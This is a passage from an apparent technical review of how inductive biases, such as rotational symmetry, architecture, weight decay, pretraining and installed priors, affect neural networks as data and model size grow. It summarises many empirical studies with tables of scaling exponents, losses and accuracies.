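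Error often falls as a power of the dataset size D, such as D^−0.3. The table compares a network that follows this curve with three hypothetical alternatives. The number in brackets is how many times as much data each alternative needs to match the first network's error.

| Examples (D) | D^−0.3 | 2·D^−0.3 | D^−0.2 | 5·D^−0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.126 (10) | 0.158 (100) | 0.126 (5.6) |
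| 1 million | 0.016 | 0.032 (10) | 0.063 (1,000) | 0.020 (1.8) |
| 100 million | 0.004 | 0.008 (10) | 0.025 (10,000) | 0.003 (0.6) |

A network that follows 2·D^−0.3 always has twice the error of the first network and needs about ten times the data to match it, because 2^(1/0.3) is about 10. The absolute gap in error shrinks from 0.063 to 0.004, so on a graph with linear scales the bias seems to stop mattering. With D^−0.2, the absolute gap also shrinks, from 0.095 to 0.021, even though the ratio of data needed to match the first network grows a hundredfold. Only the last alternative closes the error gap and stops needing extra data, overtaking the first network at about 10 million examples. On a graph with logarithmic scales, networks that differ by a constant factor appear as parallel lines, while those with different exponents appear as lines with different slopes.

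A ceiling on the score can hide these differences. Suppose two networks trained on D examples score 0.6 − D^−0.3 and 0.6 − 2·D^−0.3. Their scores are 0.537 and 0.474 with 10,000 examples, but 0.596 and 0.592 with 100 million. The second network still needs about ten times as much data to match the first.

Most large comparisons increase data, parameters and compute together. Smith and colleagues, for example, recommend increasing model size and the number of passes through the data at the same rate. A gap that narrows along the horizontal axis of such a comparison could be due to any of the three. The experiment with 9 to 303 million images is more informative about the effect of data because each network stayed the same size.

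### Symmetry in physical problems

The most careful tests of whether an inductive bias changes the scaling exponent or only a constant factor have used rotational symmetry. If we rotate a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it, and a network can have this property built in. Unlike locality in images, this property holds exactly, so more data can never contradict it.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one, whose predictions rotate, shift and reflect with its inputs. Both predicted how rigid objects move and collide. One experiment fixed each network's size, compute and number of training steps, and varied only the number of distinct examples, by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant transformer did better at every dataset size, but its lead was much larger on small datasets. This is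 consistent with Shah's rule for data added at fixed model size. Randomly rotating and shifting the examples on each pass allowed the ordinary transformer to match the equivariant one on small datasets.

Some of the lead remained even when the networks saw each example only once. In a second experiment, with practically unlimited data, Brehmer and colleagues increased the compute a thousandfold and chose the best model size for each budget. The symmetric transformer's loss was about half the ordinary one's throughout, and the exponents of the two loss curves, 0.24 and 0.27, were too close to distinguish. The advantage is a constant factor, like 2·D^−0.3 in the table. Judging by the ordinary transformer's curve, halving its loss would take about 13 times as much compute.

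On a different task, the lead grew. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million examples. They fitted the loss with the formula

L = A·N^−α + B·D^−β

The first term dominates when the model has few parameters, and the second dominates when there is little training data. The last two columns of the table give the factor by which the relevant term shrinks.

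| Network | β (data) | α (parameters) | Ten times the data | Ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.31 | 0.28 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| EGNN, uses vectors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| GemNet-OC, uses distances and angles | 0.50 | 0.52 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| eSEN, uses more detailed directional features | 0.75 | 0.82 | 5.6 | 6.6 |

These networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC, for instance, processes four atoms at a time. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also found that making eSEN's directional features more detailed improved its compute exponent. Penalising the ordinary network for asymmetric predictions did not improve its exponent. When they trained on only 1 per cent of the data for 100 passes, randomly rotating the examples stopped the ordinary network from overfitting, but eSEN's lead still grew with compute.

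The data exponents come from tracking fixed-size networks as they train on more examples. Each network saw every example once, so training time grew with the data. The parameter exponents also conflict with those of Brehmer and colleagues, who found a larger exponent for the ordinary transformer (0.91 against 0.35). Ngo and Ravanbakhsh caution that the tasks aren't directly comparable.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) compares EquiformerV2, which has built-in rotational symmetry, with an ordinary transformer at a fixed dataset size of 100,000 examples. Ten times as many parameters divided the loss by about 2.4 for EquiformerV2 but by only 1.3 for the transformer. In this case, adding parameters increased the relative benefit of the inductive bias.

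The relative benefit of one architecture over another can grow while predictions become less sensitive to the choice between them. If one network's prediction is off by 0.02 and another's by 0.01, the two predictions can't differ by more than 0.03. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's fits put the lowest achievable loss at about zero for all four networks. If the fitted curves continued to hold, increasing data and parameters together would bring every network's predictions closer to the truth, and therefore to one another, until the choice of architecture hardly changed them, even as the ratio between the errors kept growing.

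Symmetry in physics is a favourable case for building in a bias, because researchers know the right one in advance. Still, *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, finds that researchers who apply language models to data such as graphs and proteins often add specialised structure back.

### Ten architectures trained on the same text

For language, nobody knows the right structure so precisely. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. They trained every model for the same number of steps on the same collection of web text, so model size grew while the training data stayed fixed. The table gives the loss for four of the architectures, where lower is better. The listed sizes are for the standard transformer, and those of the other models differ somewhat.

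| Architecture | 16M | 60M | 223M | 738M | 2.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Transformer with gated layers | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer (adds convolution) | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The gated transformer's lead over the standard one shrank from 0.12 to zero. The Evolved Transformer started slightly ahead, then fell behind. The convolutional network fell further behind, from 0.03 at the smallest size to 0.26 at the largest. A ranking at one size may therefore not hold at another. Some of these changes may reflect how the researchers enlarged each architecture. This was not always straightforward, so they advise against drawing conclusions from their largest Switch Transformer.

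*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* cites Tay et al. and Bachmann et al. as evidence that architecture can become less important with scale. The gated transformer fits this claim, but the convolutional network shows the opposite. Tay et al. also conclude that architecture is an important consideration when scaling.

Architectures with the same pretraining loss can also perform very differently after fine-tuning. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens its representation of the text from layer to layer, had a pretraining loss of 1.61 at its largest size, the same as the standard transformer with 738 million parameters. After fine-tuning, it scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, while the standard transformer scored 78.3. The two architectures had clearly learned different things from the same text.

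### Convergence in models of the visual cortex

The clearest report of architectures converging is *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), which examined more than 600 image networks. Instead of test error, it measured how accurately a linear formula based on each network's internal features predicted recordings from the brains of macaques and humans looking at the same images.

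Architecture families scored very differently after pretraining on few images. CORnet-S, a convolutional network modelled on the brain's visual system, scored well after minimal pretraining, while vision transformers scored lower. With more data and compute, the gaps narrowed, and vision transformers could overtake CORnet-S. Many individual architectures, each kept at a fixed model size, also ended up with similar scores as their data and compute budgets grew.

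However, all the scores levelled off, and Gokce and colleagues fitted them with curves that have a ceiling. As in the example with a ceiling of 0.6, we can't tell from similar scores at the top whether the weaker architectures still need several times as much data.

The architectures also responded differently to further training. When Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned networks on the brain recordings, a small vision transformer improved more than two convolutional networks on nearly every dataset. The convolutional networks barely improved, and some got worse. The researchers suggest that the transformer adapts more easily because it has weaker built-in biases. If so, architectural bias still affected what the networks could learn from new data after their pretrained scores had converged.

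## Language models of different sizes trained on the same data

Training one language model architecture at several sizes on the same text separates the effect of model size from that of data. How far the results apply to current models depends on how much text per parameter those models are trained on. Shah and Hubinger's exchange ended on this question, and Shah predicted that powerful AI systems would be severely underparameterised.

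### Tokens per parameter

Recent models train on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models imply about 400 tokens per active parameter, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the ratio at roughly 2,000 for models meant to be cheap to run.

Developers have mostly pretrained language models on each piece of text only once. The model is therefore predicting text it hasn't seen before, so its training loss is close to its loss on unseen text. Neither loss can reach zero, because text is not fully predictable. Kim and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that the lowest achievable loss is about 1.9 nats, or 2.8 bits, per token.

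We can use this figure to estimate whether such a model could ever fit its data exactly. To reproduce its training text, the model would have to store at least 2.8 bits per token, or 56 bits per parameter at the Chinchilla ratio and 5,600 at 2,000 tokens per parameter. A parameter normally takes up 16 or 32 bits, so these models can't interpolate their data however long they train. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token have fewer tokens per parameter overall, but the conclusion is often the same. For example, a model with 400 tokens per active parameter and a twentieth of its parameters active at a time has 20 tokens per parameter in total, so it would also need 56 bits per parameter.

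Shah's forecast has therefore held for pretraining so far. Hubinger's argument that larger models are simpler covers only models with zero training error, so it doesn't apply to pretraining.

Data can still be scarce in other stages of training. Fine-tuning datasets often contain far fewer tokens than the model has parameters. Text for pretraining may also run short, and developers would then have to repeat it. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by only 3 per cent. According to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), models trained for long enough on the same tokens shift from generalising to memorising, and their loss on new text rises. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes the same problem in models that learn to fill in masked words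 instead of predicting the next one. Test loss began to rise later with more text and earlier with more parameters.

A model that is underparameterised overall can also have too little data on one subject. If a small set of facts recurs throughout its training text, the model can memorise those facts even though it is too small to memorise the whole dataset.

### Larger models and stronger regularisation

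Kim and colleagues studied training with limited text but unlimited compute. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens, repeating the text as often as it helped. With weight decay at its usual setting of 0.1, a tenfold increase in size lowered test loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the largest model did slightly worse than one with 600 million parameters.

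They then searched for the best weight decay, learning rate and number of passes over the data at each size, and stopped when changing any one setting no longer lowered the loss.

| Parameters | Weight decay | Learning rate | Passes through the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |

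With these settings, loss fell steadily with model size, roughly as 3.43 + 0.05/N, where N is the number of parameters in billions. This required tuning each size separately, since larger models were not consistently better when every model used the smallest model's weight decay.

They repeated the search with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The best weight decay rose with model size, fell with dataset size, and stayed around 0.8 when the two grew in proportion. Ridge regression gives the same pattern if the loss averages the errors, as it does in language model training. When the loss sums the errors on all D examples, the best penalty is Nσ²/r². Averaging is equivalent to dividing the penalty by D, so the best value becomes (N/D)σ²/r², which depends on model and dataset size only through their ratio. Weight decay in these models isn't exactly a ridge penalty, so the match is only suggestive.

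A higher best setting for weight decay shows that larger models need a stronger bias, but not how much they gain from it, which we can estimate from the losses. Tuned weight decay lowered the loss by about 0.1 at most at 150 million parameters and by about 0.3 at 1.4 billion, so the benefit of this bias grew with model size when the dataset size was fixed. Part of the increase may come from the shape of the largest model, which was wider than the 600-million-parameter model but had fewer layers. Kim and colleagues suspect that this shape made it overfit more.

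More data appears to reduce the improvement in loss but not the proportion of data saved. At 200 million tokens, the estimated loss of an infinitely large, well-regularised model is 0.32 below the best loss with the usual weight decay. If the fitted curves hold, this gap shrinks to about 0.11 at 20 billion tokens, but the usual recipe would still need more than twice as much text to reach the same loss. The parallel scaling curves for architectures show the same pattern.

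Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second bias on top of tuned weight decay. They also trained their models to predict each next token from a copy of the text with random words masked, which makes it harder to rely on memorised passages. They trained models of five sizes on the same 100 million tokens. The extra task lowered test loss at every size and with every random seed, by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. This is a cleaner test of benefit than the weight decay results, because the architecture and all other settings stayed the same at each size.

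Changing the bias improved the average loss only slightly, but it changed many individual predictions substantially. For the largest model, the extra task improved the loss by at least 1 nat on 6.6 per cent of test tokens and worsened it by at least 1 nat on 5.4 per cent. Some of these changes would probably have occurred between any two training runs, so they can't all be due to the masking.

One inductive bias can also substitute for another. Earlier studies had found that models trained to fill in masked words do better than ordinary language models when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced this at 257 million parameters with the usual weight decay, where the masked model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, which is close to a tie because the masked model's figures are only upper bounds on its loss. Most of the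 masked model's apparent advantage had come from too little regularisation of the ordinary model.

### Disagreement between random seeds

Kim and colleagues also trained several models on the same text, changing only the random seed, and averaged their predictions. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the text. Starting weights are an inductive bias, so disagreement between these models is a form of sensitivity to inductive bias.

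Their method of averaging happens to measure this disagreement. It averages the logarithms of the models' probabilities, exponentiates the averages, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose only two words are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while another gives 0.2 and 0.8. Whichever word comes next, the two models' average loss is 0.916, while the combined prediction of 0.5 for each word has a loss of 0.693. The drop of 0.223 depends only on how far the models disagree, and would be zero if they agreed.

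In the set-up that worked best for averaging, single models with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.71, and eight of them combined had a loss of 3.32. The difference of 0.39 reflects a large disagreement for models trained on identical data. Comparing the losses of single models would have missed this disagreement. With settings tuned for single models, the standard deviation of the loss across seeds was only 0.008.

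The disagreement appears to grow with model size. On three benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, averaging five models instead of using one raised accuracy by 3.2 points at 150 million parameters, about 4.5 points at 300 and 600 million, and 5.5 points at 1.4 billion. Shah's rule predicts this growth. However, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and a gain in accuracy is a less direct measure of disagreement than a drop in loss.

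### Generalising within an invented taxonomy

In the experiments so far, larger models gained more from added biases. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) found a useful form of generalisation that was weaker in larger models. People who learn that robins have a certain bone are more likely to expect it in sparrows than in whales. The researchers tested whether language models generalise the same way, using invented entities and properties so that the models could not have learned the answers in earlier training.

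Eight entities form a tree, with two groups of four that each split into two pairs. All eight entities share two properties, each group of four shares two more, and each pair shares another two, so members of a pair have six properties in common. The training text consists of sentences of the form "It is known that bisder gruffles deakly", which each link one entity to one property and never mention the groups.

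One member of a pair also has a *probe* property, which the text never links to any other entity. The other member is the *target*. Each of the six entities outside the pair has a *control* property of its own. The text doesn't say whether the target has the probe property or any of the controls, so the model's answer depends on how it generalises. The researchers defined the *induction advantage* as

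log p(probe | target) − average of log p(control | target)

averaged over twelve sentence templates, ten of which were absent from training. If a model gives the probe property a probability of 20 per cent and each control 5 per cent, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.39. An advantage of zero means that the model makes no use of the pair.

The researchers continued pretraining partly trained Pythia models (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 models (1 and 7 billion) on their original kinds of text. For 5,000 updates, they added four sequences of invented facts to the 28 ordinary ones in each batch. They ran each experiment three times with new vocabularies.

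The models generalised along the tree. They gave the probe property a higher probability than the controls, and this difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the researchers could reconstruct the whole tree by grouping entities with similar internal representations. The difference in probability decayed within a few hundred updates once the invented facts stopped appearing.

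With the amount of data fixed, the induction advantage fell as model size increased in both families. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise each fact quickly, so they need the categories less. The text contains 48 links between entities and shared properties, but the tree has only seven groups with two properties each. A model that can't store 48 separate facts fast enough may do better to learn which entities belong to each group and which properties they share.

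If the hypothesis is right, larger models should memorise faster and generalise along the tree more slowly. In the Pythia models, larger models memorised faster and had a lower induction advantage over the first 1,000 updates. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't establish that fast memorisation is the cause, because the researchers didn't slow memorisation in a large model to see whether induction recovered. Each model also kept the learning rate of its original training run, so learning rate varied with size.

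Insufficient regularisation is another possible explanation. Weight decay was 0.1 at every size, and Kim and colleagues found that larger models need much more than that when data are scarce. Stronger regularisation might therefore restore the induction advantage in larger models. The researchers themselves note that larger models may need more exposure to the facts, since developers normally increase data and parameters together.

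Models with more training before the invented facts appeared generally showed a larger induction advantage, the opposite of the effect of model size, although none of that training concerned the taxonomy. The researchers compared checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, keeping the learning rate and the invented facts the same. However, a model that had first learned one taxonomy was worse at learning a second that regrouped the same entities than a model that had never seen the first.

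The model-size results are hard to reconcile with Wilson's view that larger networks more strongly prefer compressible functions, because the tree describes the facts more compactly. They don't contradict Shah's rule, since the data don't determine the target's properties at any model size, and a larger model that treats each fact as separate is also following an inductive bias, though not the one the researchers were looking for.

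### Earlier training as an amount of data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a way to express the benefit of earlier training in units of data. They trained transformers of many sizes on Python code, either from scratch or after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss from scratch. They call this the *effective data transferred*, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed

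D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and positions. The table gives D_T as a multiple of D_F, calculated from the formula.

| Python characters | 100 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 250 | 600 |
| 10 million | 38 | 91 |

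The multiple falls with more data and rises with more parameters, as Shah's rule would suggest for the benefit of earlier training. Ten times the data divides the multiple by 6.6, while ten times the parameters multiplies it by only 2.4. If both grow tenfold, the multiple falls by nearly two-thirds. To keep it constant when data grows tenfold, parameters would have to grow about 140-fold. When data and parameters grow in proportion, the benefit of earlier training therefore shrinks, whereas in linear regression the influence of the starting weights stays the same. This result is a better fit for the view Hubinger rejected than any of the regression results.

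The rise with model size may occur because earlier training has more influence on a larger model, or because the larger model learned more from the English text. The formula can't separate these explanations. When Hernandez and colleagues pretrained on a mixture of English and other programming languages, the exponent for N was again 0.38, so this exponent doesn't seem to depend much on what the earlier data contained.

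When Python data were plentiful, the smallest models, with about a million parameters, reached a lower loss when trained from scratch than after pretraining. This held even when the fine-tuning data were 10 or 100 times what a model of that size could make good use of. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification* and compare pretraining to a bad set of starting weights from which the model can't recover. It is an exception to the rule that more data weaken the effect of a bias at a fixed model size. Unlike linear regression, a small deep network can apparently get stuck before it reaches the best solution. Better tuning might have helped, but the researchers did not investigate this.

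*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the loss of a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters using a formula that includes a *transfer gap*, a term that remains even with unlimited pretraining. Only more fine-tuning data can reduce the loss from this gap. The gap's size depends on how well the pretraining text suits the task, so a model can have a strong bias from pretraining and still have much to learn.

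### Effects of the earliest training data

Ossification suggests that earlier training does more lasting harm to small models. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested a similar idea by changing only the first phase of training. Some networks started on the target task and others on something else, and then all of them had the same second phase, mainly on the target task. They measured how much worse the networks that started on something else ended up on the target task.

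The first experiments used simple image networks of different widths, trained on handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. Some networks began with a phase of training on real images with random labels. Small networks that began this way made considerably more errors at the end, although a network of the same size could learn the task well if it started with the correct labels. The difference shrank sharply as networks got wider, and almost vanished in the widest. Narrow networks also tended to reuse the units that had been most active in the first phase, while wide ones relied more on other units, which may be why the early training did them less harm.

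Harwani and Zheng's experiment shows that the early phase of training did less harm in wide networks, but it doesn't show whether that phase had less influence on what they learned. Harwani and Zheng measured errors on images like the ones in training, and two wide networks can both classify such images correctly and still give different answers on unfamiliar ones. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Shah's rule, even though early training is an inductive bias and its effect on these errors fell with model size on a fixed dataset.

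The same paper reports experiments with language models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Each model trained on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, then mostly on English for the second half. The models that didn't start with English had a higher final loss on English at all three sizes. These results can't show how the effect changes with size at a fixed amount of data, because the larger models trained on more text.

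The experiments also don't isolate the effect of data order. Three-quarters of the second phase was English, so the models that began with English had 2.3 times as much English training in total, which could explain at least part of their advantage. By Harwani and Zheng's own figures, the models saw only 1.4 to 2.9 bytes of text per parameter, far less than the Chinchilla ratio, which counts tokens that usually span several bytes each. These figures conflict with their description of the models as short of capacity relative to their data.

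### Installing a prior deliberately

Most inductive biases come with the architecture or the training method, so it is hard to add one without changing anything else. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this through a network's starting weights. They defined a prior over simple artificial languages, each with a short rule such as "one or more copies of AB". They then drew many languages from this prior and adjusted the starting weights until the network could learn a new language from a few examples. At each step, they trained a copy of the network on one language, then changed the original's starting weights in the direction that would have reduced the copy's errors on new strings.

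The networks were LSTMs, an older architecture that reads text one word at a time. On 56 artificial languages not used in this preparation, a network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner with a similar prior. The prepared network came close to the Bayesian learner.

McCoy and Griffiths then trained both kinds of network on up to 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. They varied the width of the networks and the share of the text independently, which makes it possible to separate the effects of model size and dataset size. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

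| Hidden units | Share of the text | Ordinary start | Installed prior | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1/32 | 57.4 | 51.2 | 10.8% |
| 1,024 | 1/2 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | All | 19.75 | 19.67 | 0.4% |

For the widest network, training on all of the text instead of half removed most of the benefit, as one would expect if data replace the prior. The benefit was greatest along a diagonal of the grid, in small networks with little text and in large networks with a lot. Widening the network therefore increased the benefit when text was plentiful and reduced it when text was scarce.

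The researchers conjecture that two effects combine. The first is that a prior contributes less when there is more text, which would explain the small benefit for small networks with a lot of text. The second is a mismatch between the prior and English. The prior came from artificial languages with at most ten symbols, whereas the English text has a vocabulary of more than 17,000 words. A network therefore needs some English to adapt the prior, and a larger network has more weights to adapt. If they are right, the result for large networks with little text reflects this mismatch more than model size. They did not test the conjecture, for example by installing a prior from languages with larger vocabularies.

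The prior still affected the widest network after it had trained on all the text. The network with the prior was generally better than the one without it at judging sentences with several nested phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". It also assigned a higher probability to a sentence repeating. Both tendencies match patterns built into the artificial languages. The 0.4 per cent difference in perplexity understates how much the prior changed what the network learned, because ordinary test text contains few sentences on which the two networks would disagree.

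### Reliance on word overlap

Sagawa and colleagues found that larger image networks relied more on shortcuts when they fitted all their training data. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) found that larger pretrained language models mostly relied less on a shortcut, which was to assume that two texts with many words in common must agree in meaning. This assumption works for "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and "The banker saw the actor", but fails for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

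They fine-tuned a smaller and a larger version of several models on the same data, then tested them on pairs with high word overlap. Their score is the accuracy on pairs where the shortcut works minus the accuracy on pairs where it fails, so a model that always used the shortcut would score 100. The table shows the scores after one and six passes through the fine-tuning data.

| Task and model | Smaller, 1 pass | Larger, 1 pass | Smaller, 6 passes | Larger, 6 passes |
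|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, BERT | 93.7 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 14.6 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 89.7 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 4.2 |
| Paraphrase, RoBERTa | 84.4 | 76.0 | 68.2 | 70.9 |
| Paraphrase, ELECTRA | 71.8 | 74.5 | 54.4 | 51.7 |
| Answerability, ELECTRA | 37.1 | 18.1 | 35.9 | 18.8 |

The larger model relied less on the shortcut in eight of the ten comparisons. Both exceptions were in paraphrase detection, where all the models still relied heavily on it. These differences barely showed in accuracy on ordinary test data. For RoBERTa on the inference task, the larger model's shortcut score was 71 points lower after one pass, but it was only about two points more accurate. A low shortcut score doesn't always indicate understanding, because the score can also fall when a model does worse on the easy pairs. The smaller BERT's score fell partly because its accuracy on those pairs dropped from 97 to 62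 per cent.

Bandel and colleagues think that larger models learn more from rare examples, including the few in the fine-tuning data where the shortcut fails. As evidence, they show that the larger pretrained models were better mainly on improbable sentences. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, large networks also fitted the exceptions, but they did so by memorising them and learned nothing that helped with new ones. Pretraining may explain the difference, because a model that already represents grammar can learn a better rule from an exception. But some of the photograph networks had also been pretrained, and the tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether pretraining is the reason.

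### What the studies measured

The table sorts the results by what happened as models grew while the data stayed the same. It leaves out Harwani and Zheng's language models, whose training data grew with model size.

| Study | Inductive bias | Quantity measured | With more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Weight decay | Benefit | Rises |
| Kim and colleagues | Random seed | Gain from averaging models | Rises |
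| Xu and colleagues | Masked inputs | Benefit | Rises |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Pretraining on English | Benefit, in units of data | Rises while data are scarce |
| McCoy and Griffiths | Installed prior | Benefit | Rises with much text, falls with little |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Generalising by category | Strength of one preference | Falls |
| Harwani and Zheng | Early random labels (images) | Harm | Falls |
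| Bandel and colleagues | Word-overlap shortcut | Strength of one preference | Mostly falls |

Shah's rule concerns sensitivity. Only the gain from averaging comes close to measuring sensitivity, and it supports the rule. The results for weight decay and masked inputs support a related claim, that larger models gain more from regularisation when data are scarce. Weight decay and masking both discourage memorisation, and larger models memorise more easily, so these results may not extend to biases that have other effects.

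Generalising by category, which is useful in its setting, and relying on word overlap, which is harmful, both weakened as model size increased. These results count against the idea that adding parameters strengthens whatever preferences a smaller model has. They don't refute the rule that inductive biases have more influence on larger models, because a larger model can lose one preference and acquire another. The rule alone would therefore not tell us which way a larger model will generalise.

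## What the cases show together, and experiments that would decide

The six cases changed different inductive biases and measured different kinds of influence, so we can't settle the dispute by counting the results that went up and those that went down. In this table of the main experiments, "more data" means more examples at a fixed model size, and "more parameters" means a larger model on a fixed dataset.

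| Case | Varied | Fixed | Bias changed | Measured | More data | More parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | D, N | Independent features | Starting weights | Sensitivity | Falls to zero | Rises past the threshold |
| OpenAI | D, width | Training procedure | None | Test error | Usually falls | Falls, rises, falls |
| Marty and colleagues | D | Network size | None | Reliance on the easier feature | Falls | Not tested |
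| Sagawa and colleagues | N | Dataset | Reweighting | Benefit | Not tested | Falls |
| Peleg and Hein | Width, depth | Up to 32 images | SGD or random sampling | Benefit | Not tested | Rises with width only |
| Pakman and colleagues | D, width, depth | Binary weights | Gradient training or random sampling | Benefit | Mostly falls | Unclear with width, falls with depth |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | D, N | Image source | Convolution or attention | Benefit of convolution | Falls, then reverses | Falls |
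| Brehmer and colleagues | D | Network size, compute | Rotational symmetry | Benefit | Falls | Not tested |
| Tay and colleagues | N | Text, training steps | Architecture | Benefit | Not tested | Rises or falls |
| Kim and colleagues | D, N | Text source | Weight decay | Benefit | Falls | Rises |
| Kim and colleagues | N | Text | Random seed | Gain from averaging | Not tested | Rises |
| Hernandez and colleagues | D, N | Programming language | Pretraining on English | Benefit, as a multiple of the fine-tuning data | Falls | Rises |
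| McCoy and Griffiths | D, N | Text source | Installed prior | Benefit | Depends on N | Depends on D |
| Sobotka and colleagues | N | Invented facts | None | Strength of one preference | Not tested | Falls |

Only the row for linear regression gives sensitivity as both data and parameters change, and it comes from a formula. Among trained networks, Kim and colleagues' averaging over random seeds comes closest to measuring sensitivity, but only across model sizes.

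### Why the results seem to conflict

Pakman and colleagues found that the benefit of gradient training mostly fell as data grew. Zhouluo (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, found that the benefit of architecture rose instead. Zhouluo trained seven networks on five dataset sizes, from 5,000 to 50,000 images, without weight decay or data augmentation. As the dataset grew, ResNet18's lead in accuracy over a plain multilayer network increased from 20.7 to 30.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and from 12.1 to 33.6 on CIFAR-100.

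These results are compatible because a lead in accuracy has to grow before it can shrink. With no training images, both networks would score at chance and the lead would be zero. The network with the good bias needs some data to pull ahead, and only later can the other catch up. On CIFAR-10 the lead had almost stopped growing by 30,000 images, but it was still growing on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class. Pakman and colleagues used easier images, and their networks had probably passed the peak by 30 examples.

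Published accuracies also put limits on sensitivity. Two networks with accuracies a and b must disagree on at least a fraction |a − b| of the test inputs, and can disagree on at most 2 − a − b, or on all of them if that number exceeds one. The table applies these limits to two of the comparisons.

| Networks compared | Smallest dataset | Largest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch training and random sampling, MNIST | 30.2 to 100% | 13.5 to 36.5% |
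| ResNet18 and plain network, CIFAR-10 | 20.7 to 92.8% | 30.9 to 59.7% |

In the first comparison, disagreement almost certainly fell as data grew. In the second, it may have fallen too, even though the benefit rose by ten points. So Zhouluo's result doesn't contradict Shah's rule. We would need the networks' individual predictions to test the rule.

The results for model size conflict for another reason, which is that the biases work in different ways. Larger models memorise more, so they gain more from weight decay, which limits memorisation. Convolution builds in structure that a larger transformer can learn from the same images, so its benefit can shrink as models grow. Reweighting changes which errors count most, so it stops helping once a model makes no training errors.

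The benefit of a bias also depends on the biases a network already has. Zhouluo added wavelet features, which describe local detail in an image and contain no information that isn't already in it. These features raised the plain network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.2 to 61.2 per cent but lowered ResNet18's from 86.8 to 85.0 per cent.

### Tests on ambiguous data

The most direct way to see an inductive bias is to train networks on data that fit several rules and find out which rule they learn. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) did this in *What They Do When in Doubt* with networks that turn one string of symbols into another. In one task, the only training example paired an input of 40 a's with an output of 40 b's. A network could learn from this to write one b for every a, or to write 40 b's whatever the input.

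Among 100 trained networks of each kind, all the LSTMs without attention learned to count, while 97 per cent of the transformers and 98 per cent of the convolutional networks always wrote 40 b's. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but changing the architecture changed the answer to almost every new string.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni also varied the number of layers, their width and the embedding size, which is how many numbers represent each symbol. The preferred rule changed in only 3 of 136 comparisons. But the share of networks that followed a rule perfectly sometimes changed a great deal, as these results for 20 or more networks per setting show.

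| Network and rule | Sizes tried | Share following the rule |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention, counting | 1, 3 and 10 layers | 100, 80 and 6% |
| LSTM without attention, doubling | 128, 512 and 1,024 units | 0, 94 and 75% |
| LSTM without attention, composition | Embedding of 16, 64 and 256 | 0, 95 and 95% |
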